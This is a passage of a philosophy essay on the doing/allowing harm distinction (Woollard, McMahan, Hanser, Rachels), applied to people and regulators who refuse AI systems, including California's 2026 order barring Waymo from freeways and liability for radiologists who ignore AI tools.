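Woollard returns to Foot's chain of events and tries to say when a person's conduct is part of it. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains Woollard's answer with three cases about a car on a slope above a cliff, with a driver inside. If I push the car and it goes over the edge, I kill the driver. If the car is already rolling and I don't put a rock in its way, I let the driver die. If a rock is already in its way and I remove it, Woollard thinks I still only let the driver die, although I have acted.

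Her explanation depends on what she calls substantial facts. Positive facts, about what is the case, are substantial, but negative facts, about what is not the case, are substantial only if they go against what we normally take for granted. I do harm when the fact about my conduct and every fact linking it to the harm are substantial. "I pushed the car" and "the car rolled over the edge" are both positive facts, so I did harm. But when I remove the rock, my action leads to the death through the negative fact that no rock was in the way. That fact is not substantial, because we don't normally expect a slope to have a rock in the right place. My conduct is therefore a condition of the chain of events but not part of it.

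Surprise explains why someone can do harm by failing to do something. An actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance because audiences expect the actors to be there. Surprise also explains why a man who sucks all the oxygen out of a room kills the person inside, even though the victim dies from a lack of oxygen.

Woollard adds that the absence of a barrier is part of the chain when the barrier belongs to the victim, when its owner has legitimately authorised its use to protect him, or when he has some claim to it besides needing it. On this rule, if the driver had put the rock there to protect himself, I kill him by removing it.

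Blair's main objection is that whether an act counts as killing can't depend on what people are used to. A woman who is tired of thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief steals the car and dies on a steep hill. Woollard can count this as doing harm because we expect cars to have brakes. But in a neighbourhood where everyone did the same, a missing cable would surprise nobody, so by Woollard's reasoning the woman would only be allowing harm. Woollard's test also seems to imply that in a long war fought with bombs that kill by using up the oxygen in the air, the people who set them off would eventually no longer count as killing anyone.

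Blair also imagines that I push a car and the push starts a landslide, which washes away a rock that would have stopped the car. The driver's death depends on the absence of a rock, as in the case where I removed one, yet I have obviously killed the driver. Woollard replied that the missing rock is not my only connection to the death, because the death would still have depended on my push if someone else had removed the rock. Blair then pointed to a stabbing, in which the victim dies because no blood reaches the brain. If the lack of blood had not depended on the stabber, the death would not have depended on him either.

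Woollard's rule about ownership could handle the stabbing, since a person's blood belongs to him if anything does, and the bombs, since people surely have a claim to the air around them. Blair's hardest case for the rule is the woman without a brake cable, because the car is hers and the thief has no claim to its brakes.

### Removing a barrier

Foot and Quinn disagree most sharply about someone who removes whatever was holding back a danger. This person always allows harm on the usual reading of Foot's account, but always does harm on Quinn's account unless it is amended. In his 1993 article *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan looked for empirical criteria for sorting these cases and concluded that some are killings and others are not.

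In one of McMahan's examples, someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he kills her. If the firefighter moves it to another building to catch two other people, McMahan thinks that he lets her die. The enemy's malice might be affecting our judgement, so Woollard gives both agents the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped nearby. If he takes back his own net, he lets the jumper die, but if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, he kills the jumper.

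McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, explains such cases by asking whether the person who removes the protection also provides it. Suppose a swimmer is towing a drowning man to shore when the man panics and begins to pull the swimmer under. The swimmer shoves him away, and the man drowns. The shove led directly to the man's death, but the swimmer has only stopped saving him, and it would be strange if trying to save the man made the swimmer his killer.

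According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan's full test is that a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if she provided it herself and it either still needs something from her or has not yet begun to work. Suppose a worker sealed a cracked pipe at a factory some years ago, which kept toxic chemicals out of the water supply. If he now removes the seal and the chemicals kill someone, then on McMahan's account he kills her, because she was already safe without any further help from him. The firefighter's net may also stand up by itself, but removing it merely allows harm because it has not yet caught anyone.

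Protection counts as "needing something from her" if it keeps using her body, money or machines, even if she makes no effort. She can also act through someone else, as when a doctor flips a switch at her request, or when one doctor takes over a patient from another and stops a treatment that the other began. If she caused the danger, withdrawing her help can make her a killer. McMahan says that the withdrawal is still a case of letting die, but that it turns what she did earlier into a killing.

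An executioner who owns the gallows is an awkward case for McMahan. An innocent man stands on the trap door with a noose round his neck, and the executioner pulls the lever. McMahan's test may imply that the executioner merely let the man die, because the trap door was keeping the man alive and belonged to the executioner. The case is easier for Samuel Rickless, who follows Foot in treating the removal of barriers as allowing harm. He says that nothing was threatening the man until the executioner pulled the lever, so pulling it simply started a harmful chain of events.

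*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) rejects the idea that it matters who provides the help. It argues that I let something happen only if it would have happened had I made no decision. A patient on my life-support machine would go on living if I made no decision, so when I switch it off I cause his death, whoever owns the machine, even though the disease may still be what kills him. The paper also argues that McMahan tacitly relies on a moral judgement. He counts the machine as continuing aid because it "properly" belongs to me, which seems to mean that I have a right to decide how it is used.

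McMahan's test depends on ownership, which is at least partly a moral matter, but it doesn't simply label permissible acts as letting die. Suppose a man pulls his own net from under a falling person to protect its frame from the heat of the fire. Under McMahan's test, he still lets the person die, although many people would call this murder.

Ownership leads to stranger results in a case about fish. McMahan accepts that if I take fish I have bred out of my own aquarium, it is not unreasonable to say that I let them die, though he admits that the case is unclear. His critics add a fish from the sea that has slipped into the tank. If I empty the tank, I apparently kill the sea fish but let the others die, because only the others are mine.

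### The respirator and the dyke

Doctors face the problem of barriers whenever they turn off a respirator. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, uses "Standard View" for the claim that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die. McMahan's test supports this claim if the doctor acts with proper authority, because the hospital provides the machine and keeps it running. Under the same test, an enemy of the patient who sneaks in and turns off the machine kills the patient. Quinn's test classifies both acts as doing harm, while Foot's, as it is usually read, classifies both as allowing it.

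An obvious difficulty for the Standard View is that the patient dies because of what the doctor does. Bronner answers that "killing" and "causing death" each have two meanings. In a wide sense, a person causes whatever depends on her conduct, which would make her a cause of every death she could have prevented. In a narrower sense, she causes only what she does and not what she allows. The Standard View needs only the narrower sense, but that sense is no clearer than the distinction between doing and allowing, so we can't use it to decide whether the doctor kills the patient or lets the patient die.

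In a similar British case in 1993, the Law Lords authorised the removal of a feeding tube from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and treated this as letting him die. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* objects that not replacing an empty bag of food would have been letting him die, but that taking out the tube caused his death. McMahan thinks this difference doesn't matter. Someone who is keeping a patient alive with his own machine lets the patient die whether he disconnects it or doesn't recharge its battery.

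The same questions apply to a boy who has put his finger in a leaking dyke. If he gets hungry and leaves, and the dyke bursts, McMahan's test implies that he lets the townspeople die. He was providing the protection, and it depended on his staying there. The verdict changes with the details:

- If a stranger pulls the boy's finger out, the stranger kills them, because the protection was not his to withdraw.
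- If the boy plugs the hole with cement, and returns a year later to chip it out, he kills them, as the worker at the factory did.
- If the boy made the hole himself, leaving is still a letting die, but it turns his making of the hole into a killing.

Quinn's test implies that the boy kills the townspeople even when he gets hungry and leaves, because pulling his finger out is an action. This is hard to accept, since he did not cause the leak. If he had never come to the dyke, the town would have flooded sooner, and nobody would have said he killed anyone.

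### Hanser's third category

Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a third category, distinct from both killing and letting die. Like killing, it is a way of doing harm, because the agent makes someone worse off and does not merely fail to help. But Hanser held that, other things being equal, it is morally no worse than letting die.

He distinguishes preventing a rescue from killing by the kind of harm it does. Suppose a man gives someone a poison that will take six months to work. Another man had planned to shoot the victim that day, but gives up his plan when he hears about the poison. The victim lives six months longer because of the poison, but the poisoner still kills him and still harms him. By contrast, moving a rock out of the way of a runaway car harms the driver only because the rock would have saved him. If a bomb would have killed him as soon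 as the car stopped at the rock, moving the rock would not have harmed him.

Hanser argues that preventing a rescue is on a par with letting die by considering what people may do to save a larger number. A person may leave one man to die to reach five others. Hanser thinks she may also dislodge a rock that would have saved one driver if that is the only way to bring life-saving medicine to five people. But she may not kill one person to reach the five. Hanser suggests that this difference between preventing a rescue and killing may also explain why someone under fire may duck, even if the bullet then hits the person behind him, but may not grab that person as a shield. Someone who ducks only stops his own body from protecting the person behind him.

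If Hanser is right, Foot and Quinn have the wrong explanation of why killing is worse than letting die. Both say that negative rights (rights against interference) are stronger than positive rights (rights to help). Preventing a rescue infringes a negative right, yet Hanser holds that it is no worse than letting die, which infringes a positive one. He therefore explains the difference by what the rights protect. On his view, killing infringes a right to go on living, while preventing a rescue and letting die both infringe a right to life-saving aid, the first by taking the aid away and the second by not giving it.

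A good test of this view is the case of a man who holds a lifeguard on the beach until a drowning swimmer goes under. This seems much worse than just watching the swimmer drown, and it is natural to say that he killed the swimmer. Hanser can accept that it is worse, because other things are not equal. The man wrongs the lifeguard as well as the swimmer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is worse than letting die when the aid does not belong to the agent. Hanser also suggests that when people call a malicious act of this kind killing, they may only be stressing how bad it is.

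But suppose the man stops the lifeguard to send her to five people drowning further along the beach, and the one swimmer dies as a result. This case supports Hanser, because what the man does seems no worse than if he had been the lifeguard and chosen the five himself, whereas it would clearly be wrong to hold the swimmer's head under water to save five people. Now suppose the man pulls the lifeguard away from the swimmer to save his own wife. It would be permissible for him to save her himself and let the swimmer drown, but taking the swimmer's rescuer seems wrong. To explain this, Hanser has to rely on whose help it was, just as McMahan does. They would agree that the man acts badly, and disagree only about whether to call it killing.

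Other philosophers have objected to the category itself or to Hanser's view of how bad it is. Rickless thinks that no third category is needed, since removing a barrier is a way of allowing harm and seems like killing only when the agent is malicious. Timothy Hall accepts a third category, which he calls denying resources, but thinks that it differs morally from both killing and letting die, and that how bad it is depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between doing harm and allowing harm. They argue that people must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, and more still to avoid doing harm. With Matthew Lindauer, they have also published studies in which ordinary people treated removing a barrier as different from both doing and allowing harm. This is some evidence that Hanser was right to separate the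 category but wrong to rank it with letting die.

The table applies each test to three people: a donor who cancels her own payment to a starving child, an enemy who unplugs a patient's respirator, and a man who holds back a lifeguard.

| Account | What decides the case | Donor | Enemy | Man on the beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot, as usually read | Starting or sustaining the harmful chain of events | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
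| Quinn, without amendments | Whether the most direct contribution is an action | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| The test Kagan considered | Whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Bennett | Whether most other movements would have avoided the death | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Woollard | Whether substantial facts link the conduct to the death | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm |
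| McMahan | Whether the agent was still providing the protection | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Hanser | Whether the agent took away a rescue that would have happened | Prevents a rescue, no worse than letting die | Prevents a rescue, worse than letting die | Prevents a rescue, worse than letting die |

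## What drivers, doctors, regulators and critics do when they refuse

### Drivers

Suppose a woman who could have taken a robotaxi home drives herself instead, and hits and kills a cyclist. She has killed him on Foot's, Quinn's, Bennett's, Woollard's and McMahan's accounts, because she drove the car that struck him and there was no barrier or offer of help for her to withdraw. The same crash in 1990, before there were robotaxis, would also have been a killing. Turning down the safer car therefore affects whether she had a good enough reason to put the cyclist at risk, not whether she killed him.

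Most people think ordinary driving is worth its risks. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, accept this for now but argue that driving will become wrong once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and put others at less risk. They say it will then be wrong for the same reason as drunk driving. Someone with two equally effective ways of doing something must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk, even if the safer one is modestly more burdensome for her. Avoiding drunk driving sometimes means waiting for hours or finding a sober friend, whereas giving up driving altogether would only mean losing the pleasure of it, which people could still have on a race track.

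Bhargava and Berkey count even a 5 or 10% greater risk of death or serious injury as significant, so the comparison with drunk drivers doesn't require sober drivers to be as dangerous. This threshold is demanding, since it would also forbid buying the heavier of two equally priced cars if its weight made it 10% more likely to kill pedestrians. They could reply that people take such choices too lightly.

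The principle is harder to apply to an unusually good driver, who might be no more dangerous than a mediocre driverless car. But to match a car with 80% fewer injury crashes than an average driver, she would have to be exceptional. Even if the robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile it carried her, it would impose only about 40% of an average driver's risk (two miles at 20% each).

The four conditions don't yet hold for most Americans. Waymo carries passengers in only 15 metropolitan areas, and driving is usually cheaper than hailing a ride for people who already own cars. Bhargava and Berkey compare the burdens that each trip places on each person, so their argument doesn't imply that most people who drive today act wrongly. A ban on robotaxis would also make the first condition false, because drivers would have no robotaxi to refuse. Anyone who blames the ban for road deaths therefore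 can't also blame those drivers for refusing one.

### Doctors and hospitals

A radiologist who ignores an AI tool and overlooks a tumour usually lets the patient die rather than kills them, because the cancer was already growing before she saw the scan. The radiologists in the mock malpractice suits described earlier were in this position, and jurors mostly sided against them, so people can evidently hold a doctor liable without thinking she killed the patient.

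Two of the accounts complicate this verdict. If the radiologist had never existed, a colleague would have read the scan and might have found the tumour, so she may have done harm on the test that Kagan considered. On Woollard's account, the answer depends on what people take for granted. Nobody is astonished today when a radiologist misses a faint tumour. If AI tools became so good and common that everyone expected such tumours to be found, missing one might count as doing harm. It is odd that a change in what people expect could make a doctor a killer, and this problem resembles Blair's objection about the neighbourhood where everyone removes their brake cables.

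A radiologist who overlooks a cancer can also unintentionally prevent a rescue. For example, she might report that the scan is clear, leading the patient to cancel an appointment with a second doctor who would have found the cancer.

When a patient dies of a treatment, the doctor who gave it has killed him. She may have overridden a tool's warning that a chemotherapy dose was ten times too high, or operated on a lump that the tool had correctly identified as harmless. Ignoring the tool plays the same role here as turning down the robotaxi did. The doctor would have killed the patient even if the tool had not existed, but its warning makes her decision much harder to justify.

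A hospital that never buys a diagnostic tool allows deaths from disease. If it buys the tool and cancels the subscription a year later, McMahan's test implies that it lets patients die, because it was still paying for the protection it withdrew. But Quinn's test, without amendments, implies that the hospital does harm, because cancelling is an action. If the hospital forbids its doctors to use a tool they already have on their own computers, it prevents a rescue, because the doctors would have provided the help themselves.

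### Bans on systems that other people would use

A legislator who bans robotaxis keeps a safer car from people who would have used it, and also keeps human taxi drivers at work. The first effect seems to fit Hanser's third category, preventing a rescue. The second makes the ban different from holding back a lifeguard, because a drowning swimmer is in danger whether or not anyone stops the lifeguard. A pedestrian whom a taxi driver will kill next March isn't in danger from him yet, and he might never have been on her street if robotaxis had replaced him.

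A closer comparison is a drunk man about to hand his keys to a sober friend. A third man pulls the friend away, and the drunk man drives off and kills someone. On Foot's account, the third man could be doing harm, because he kept a harmful chain of events going when it was about to stop, or allowing harm, because he removed an obstacle to it. Foot gives no way to choose between these descriptions. "Preventing a rescue" seems a better description, because he takes away the safer driver but doesn't make the drunk man drive. A ban on robotaxis likewise leaves people free to take the bus and drivers free to be careful.

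Whether a legislator acts at all can depend on what the law already says. The bill that failed in the D.C. Council committee would have permitted driverless taxis, so the members who voted no left the law as it was, whereas legislators who pass a new ban change it. On Quinn's test, the no votes might count as allowing harm and the ban as doing it, even if passengers are equally unable to ride in either case. But the city made the D.C. rule, and its officials would enforce it against any company that broke it, so the city prevents the service even if the committee members only let it go on doing so. The vote was 3–3, so any member who voted no could have advanced the bill by switching sides, but none could have put a robotaxi on the road without the rest of the Council.

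### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, California withdrew a permission that Waymo had been using for a year. Waymo's cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes since the spring. The Washington Times (2026) reports six cases around Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It told the federal road-safety regulator that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

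Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to the freeways in July. But they kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The incident on Route 101 near Burlingame was on 5 November. The next day, an officer had to swerve in front of the robotaxi that was trying to pass the highway patrol (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

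California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from testing driverless cars or carrying passengers on the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones" where people and equipment were present, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane incidents. But if each of the eleven incidents in October and November had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that nobody would be hurt. The true risk was probably much lower, but eleven incidents are too few to show that. The department could reasonably think that a car might hit a worker, even though none had.

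It is also unclear whether the order removed a safer system at all, since Waymo's comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. If robotaxis are safer on freeways overall, the order has different effects on different people:

| Person at risk | Source of the danger | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Worker in a closed lane | A robotaxi that drives into the work zone | Stops the source of danger |
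| Motorist on the freeway | A human driver making a trip that a robotaxi would have made | Keeps the more dangerous driver on the road |
| Passenger who still needs the freeway | The human driver she hires instead | Takes away a safer ride |
| Cyclist on a city street | A robotaxi that would have been on the freeway | Moves a danger towards the cyclist |

For the worker, it would be strange to say that California removed a barrier to harm, because the robotaxi was the danger. The state acted as it would against a haulage company whose lorries kept driving through roadworks. But human drivers hit road workers too, so he might also lose some protection if robotaxis were otherwise less likely than human drivers to hit him.

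For the motorist and the passenger, the order does look like the removal of protection. McMahan's test depends on who was providing that protection, which isn't obvious here because Waymo supplied the cars and California supplied the freeway and the permit. Similarly, if a firefighter sets up a net on somebody's lawn and the owner orders him to remove it, both were contributing something the net needed. The test doesn't clearly settle whether the owner is withdrawing her own help or interfering with the firefighter's.

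Woollard's answer depends on how surprising it is that there are no robotaxis on the freeway. They had been there for only a year, and in only a few metropolitan areas, so hardly anyone had come to expect them. Their absence is therefore a condition of the motorist's death but not part of the chain of events that kills him. If people had come to expect robotaxis after thirty years of using them, the same order might count as doing harm.

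When California doesn't let Waymo use the freeway, some of its cars take city streets instead, where they meet pedestrians and cyclists. The state has then moved a danger onto people who weren't facing it, which is closer to doing harm than anything it does to motorists. The extra danger is probably small, because Waymo's record on city streets is good.

Waymo also took its cars off freeways in the other states where it used them, although California could not require this. Suppose two people who would otherwise have taken a robotaxi that week die in crashes in human-driven cars, one in Los Angeles and one in Phoenix. On McMahan's test, Waymo lets the person in Phoenix die, because it has withdrawn protection it was providing. California may have prevented the rescue of the person in Los Angeles.

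But the state prevented a rescue in Los Angeles only if Waymo would otherwise have gone on driving there. Someone who shoots a man kills him even if a second gunman was about to do it, but holding back a lifeguard prevents no rescue if she had already decided to stay in her chair. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May without being ordered to. On 19 November it filed a new recall, and Rivers explains that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. While Waymo is willing to keep them off anyway, the order may make no difference to how many people die.

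A person can believe that robotaxis are safer than human drivers and still approve of the order. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says the data show they are safer, but he described the order as a chance to improve a technology that often "can't understand context". WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman, the safety researcher who wants a billion miles of evidence about deaths, called the firmer approach a good thing.

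### Whether a driverless car can do harm

If a robotaxi had hit a worker on Route 101, it isn't obvious who would have killed him, because nobody was at the wheel. People have a right not to be killed by other people, but lightning doesn't violate anyone's rights. In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard asks whether a driverless car is more like a driver or lightning.

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves think a driverless car is more like lightning than an agent. They argue that acting intentionally requires beliefs or desires, which require consciousness, and that driverless cars aren't conscious. Christian List thinks a driverless car could be an agent without being conscious, as a company is. Sven Nyholm thinks that as long as people can adjust a machine and switch it off, they and the machine act together, and the people are responsible.

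Woollard argues that we can decide whether the car's victims have a complaint without settling this dispute, because people can do harm through objects. Quinn had said that they do so when they control an object and intend what it does. His example is a passenger who lets a train keep going and run someone over. Woollard gives two counterexamples. In the first, a man could stop a log rolling towards his enemy but leaves it alone because he wants his enemy hurt. He intends the harm but only allows it. In the second, a driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian is too frightened to turn the wheel. She doesn't move or intend the harm, but she still does it, because we treat the car almost as an extension of her body.

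We treat ordinary cars this way partly out of long habit, and we have no such habit for driverless ones. Woollard thinks there may be no fact yet about who is acting when a driverless car moves. Society might have to decide whether to attribute the car's movements to the company, the owner or the user, or to treat the car as an agent itself. Woollard thinks that once people adopt such a decision, the ordinary rule against doing harm really does apply, so the decision wouldn't be a pretence.

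Woollard rules out only the option of having no such rule for driverless cars. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it continues. Woollard thinks the car must stop, as a human driver would have to, and that the simplest explanation is that continuing would be doing harm.

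A sceptic could accept that the car must stop but say that perhaps the engineers would do harm by building a car that drives over people, while the car itself does nothing in the morally important sense. Even then, the worker's death is more than a natural accident, which is what matters for the California order. Waymo owns the cars, writes their software and can take all of them off the freeway at once, while the passenger controls almost nothing. If anyone does harm when a Waymo hits a worker, it is most plausibly Waymo. In that case, the department was stopping a company from imposing a risk of killing people.

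Woollard also argues that we could ask more of an empty driverless car than of a human driver. A driver doesn't usually have to put her own body in the way of a crash to save strangers, because her body is hers. An empty car has no comparable claim and no passenger to be hurt. Instead of refusing driverless cars altogether, a regulator could therefore allow them on the road on the condition that empty ones risk damage to prevent deaths. This would be too much to ask of the companies if it exposed them to murder charges or was technically very difficult, but otherwise they would lose only property.

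### Critics and other people's choices

Elon Musk told journalists in 2016 that "you're killing people" if an article puts readers off autonomous vehicles. Journalists can discourage people from using the vehicles but can't ban them. The Teslas then on the road still needed an attentive driver, and Musk was only predicting safer technology, so the journalists were not yet turning anyone away from a system that had been shown to be safer.

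Suppose a critic writes an article about a self-driving car's crash, and a man reads it, drives himself to work and kills a cyclist. The man has killed the cyclist. The critic's contribution depends on the man's decision, because he could have read the article and taken the safer self-driving car anyway. A ban removes that choice, so a critic has less to answer for than a regulator whose decision leads to the same number of deaths.

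How much the reader's choice reduces the writer's responsibility depends on what the reader chose. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we don't usually trace a harm back to one person when a second person freely and deliberately brought it about, knowing what he was doing. If the reader dies in his own car, he at least chose to take that risk. But if he hits a cyclist, he didn't choose to do that, and the cyclist never read the article. The writer can therefore defend himself better by pointing to the reader's free choice when the reader's family blames him than when the cyclist's family does.

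A critic's responsibility also depends on whether her reports are true. If she invents crashes, she takes away readers' chance to make an informed choice, and it would be fair to hold her responsible for much of what follows. Accurate reports of crashes and other failures give people information they need to judge whether a system is safer than human drivers. Sometimes such reports also make the cars safer. Video of the robotaxi trying to pass the highway patrol circulated widely before the public learned of California's order.

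Musk's reasoning also applies to enthusiasts. Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove into a lorry. If journalists kill the people who die because an article discouraged somebody from using such a car, then salesmen kill the people who die because an advertisement persuaded somebody to use one. Musk could answer that his advice would prevent more deaths than it caused. That might make it better advice, but it wouldn't explain why only the journalists count as killers.

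### Rescue and negligence in law

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. Someone who watches a man drown when she could have thrown him a rope has usually broken no law. The exceptions include parents and people who caused the danger. France and Germany make it a crime not to help in an emergency when one easily could.

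Common-law courts hold people liable for leaving out a precaution while doing something risky. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing barges of coal up the American east coast when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. One of the masters said he would have put into harbour if he had heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

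The gale sank the barges, so a philosopher might ask whether the tug owner did harm or allowed it. The court didn't need to answer that, because the owner had taken other people's property to sea without a radio, a cheap device that would have made the trip safer. By the same reasoning, a driver can't defend herself by saying that everyone else still drives. Applying the case to robotaxis would extend it considerably, though, because the tug owner only had to add a radio, while the driver would have to give up driving.

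The case fits doctors better. Once a doctor has taken on a patient, she owes him reasonable care, and courts can hold her liable for a death she merely allowed. They usually judge her by what other doctors do, which protects her if she doesn't use AI while few others do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), however, the Supreme Court of Washington state relied on *The T.J. Hooper* to hold two eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma, even though eye doctors did not routinely test patients under forty. A radiologist who doesn't use an AI tool to read scans could be in a similar position, especially since a lawyer can run the tool on an old scan to see whether it finds a tumour the radiologist missed.

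Courts can also hold someone liable for preventing a rescue, even if he had no duty to attempt one. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a man ran into a California bar and said someone was being threatened in another bar across the road. The bartender would neither call the police nor let him use the phone, and the threatened man was shot dead. A state appeals court held that a jury could find the bartender's employer liable because the bartender had blocked someone else's attempt to help.

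Regulators are in a different legal position from the bartender. California's Government Code generally protects public bodies from injury claims over granting, refusing or withdrawing a permit when the law leaves the decision to them. If someone dies on a Los Angeles freeway in a crash with a human driver who would have taken a Waymo, the family can sue the driver, but a claim against the Department of Motor Vehicles would almost certainly fail.

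## Whether killing is worse, and whether that holds for governments

A court can dismiss a claim against a regulator without deciding whether the regulator did wrong, so a dismissal doesn't settle the moral charge that keeping AI from people is a "form of murder". Doctors, regulators and critics mostly let people die or prevent their rescue, and the charge also holds only if doing so is as bad as killing.

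James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In his first case, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. In his second, Jones plans to drown his cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The only difference is that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his die, and Rachels expected readers to agree that Jones behaves as badly as Smith. He concluded that typical killings are worse than typical cases of letting die only because of other factors, such as the killer's motives.

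Even if Rachels is right, his argument does little to support the charge against refusers. Jones seems as bad as Smith largely because he wants the boy dead, and few refusers want anyone dead. If most killings are so bad because of the killer's motives, most refusals are still not as bad as most killings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two doubts about whether the bathtub cases are as alike as they look. Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith had no chance to let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him rather than leave him to drown. This man seems worse than Smith or Jones. Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die, though the man's eagerness to do it himself might also explain it. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones,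 if that would bring the boy back to life.

Shelly Kagan rejects both sides' use of such pairs. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters, it matters in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this to the idea that an act's wrongness is a sum to which each factor always adds the same amount. But factors might multiply, or combine in some other way. Other pairs also point in the opposite direction from Rachels's. Suppose one rescuer lets a swimmer drown because she can reach five others only by leaving him, while another drowns a swimmer because she can reach five others only by killing him. The numbers and motives are the same, yet the second rescuer seems to act far worse. The reasoning Rachels uses to infer from the bathtub pair that killing is never worse in itself could also be used to infer from the swimmers that it always is.

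Warren Quinn explained how both reactions could be right. He thought the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify a harm. Suppose saving two people justifies letting one die, but it takes saving a hundred to justify killing one. Smith and Jones save nobody, so neither has any justification, and they can be equally bad. Quinn compared this with the right to keep people out of your home. The police can override it more easily than your neighbours can, but an unjustified police raid is, if anything, worse than an unjustified break-in by a neighbour.

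A minister who keeps out a safer system because a competitor bribed him has no justification for the deaths, and saying that he only let people die would hardly help him. The distinction between killing and letting die matters more for someone who refuses for a fairly good reason, such as honest doubts about the tests. That reason might justify letting people die but not killing them.

### A person's say over their own body

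Quinn argued that killing needs more justification than letting die. If both needed the same amount, other people could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose. Killing you would be wrong if you stood to lose more, but only because of the balance of gains and losses, so your refusal would never make a difference. Quinn concluded that your body would then in effect belong to the community, and that it is yours only if your refusal can sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs.

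Frances Howard-Snyder objected that other rules would also give people some say. For example, morality could rank rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. That would be arbitrary, but she thought Quinn had given no better reason for ranking rights against harm above rights to help.

Fiona Woollard uses the idea of imposition to try to explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it. When one person harms another, she imposes on something that belongs to him. When morality requires her to save him, his need imposes on her body or belongings. Woollard thinks that nothing would really belong to us without protection from both kinds of imposition, so morality must include a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. Rights that stopped at the waist would not give us this protection, because other people could still use half of each person's body.

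Someone might object that if a man's body belongs to him, he should also have a claim to be rescued from drowning, since he is about to lose it. Woollard can reply that belonging is about what people may do to one another or demand of one another. Drowning doesn't put the man under anyone's authority, but a rule that strangers must always save him would give him authority over them. Still, people can own something without being permitted to refuse every request for it, however small, as they own their wages and also owe tax on them.

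Jonathan Bennett denied that killing is worse in itself than letting die. He thought it usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. A person can avoid killing by doing almost anything else, whereas a rescue often takes effort. On his view, we should ask how hard it would have been for the refuser to accept the system, and a legislator can avoid passing a ban with no effort.

### The duty of easy rescue

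Most people who think killing is worse also accept that we must sometimes save strangers. In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, Rulli and Millum (2014) describe the usual form of this duty, which requires a person to prevent serious harm to someone else when she can do so with minimal sacrifice. Anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond has to wade in, even if it ruins her clothes and makes her late for work.

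It is less clear how great a sacrifice would excuse her. Many bioethicists say that she need not accept a very significant risk, cost or burden. But many people think that a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that is the only safe way to save a child on the tracks. Psychiatrists have to warn anyone a dangerous patient threatens, although breaking a patient's confidence can expose a doctor to legal penalties.

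Cheap rescues also become expensive together if the need keeps recurring. In one of Rulli and Millum's examples, researchers in sub-Saharan Africa are studying another disease when a participant falls ill with cerebral malaria. They could treat her cheaply, so it seems they must. But they could treat her neighbours just as cheaply, and anyone abroad with money to spare could pay for the same drugs. If each rescue is a duty, together they could take up most of a person's time and money.

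We could let people stop helping once they had given enough in total, but they would still need a way to decide whom to help first. Rulli and Millum look instead at people's roles. Doctors owe more to their own patients than to other sick people. Public institutions owe most to the population they serve, and can spread the burden so that nobody has to give up very much.

Using an AI tool is often a rescue of this repeated kind. A radiologist who spends a minute checking the AI's marks on each of fifty scans uses nearly an hour of her day, and probably none of those scans will be the one on which a life depends. A passer-by could hardly owe strangers an hour a day for the rest of her life. But the hospital pays the radiologist to find these patients' tumours, and it can give her the time to do so, partly because the AI reduces the number of readings needed.

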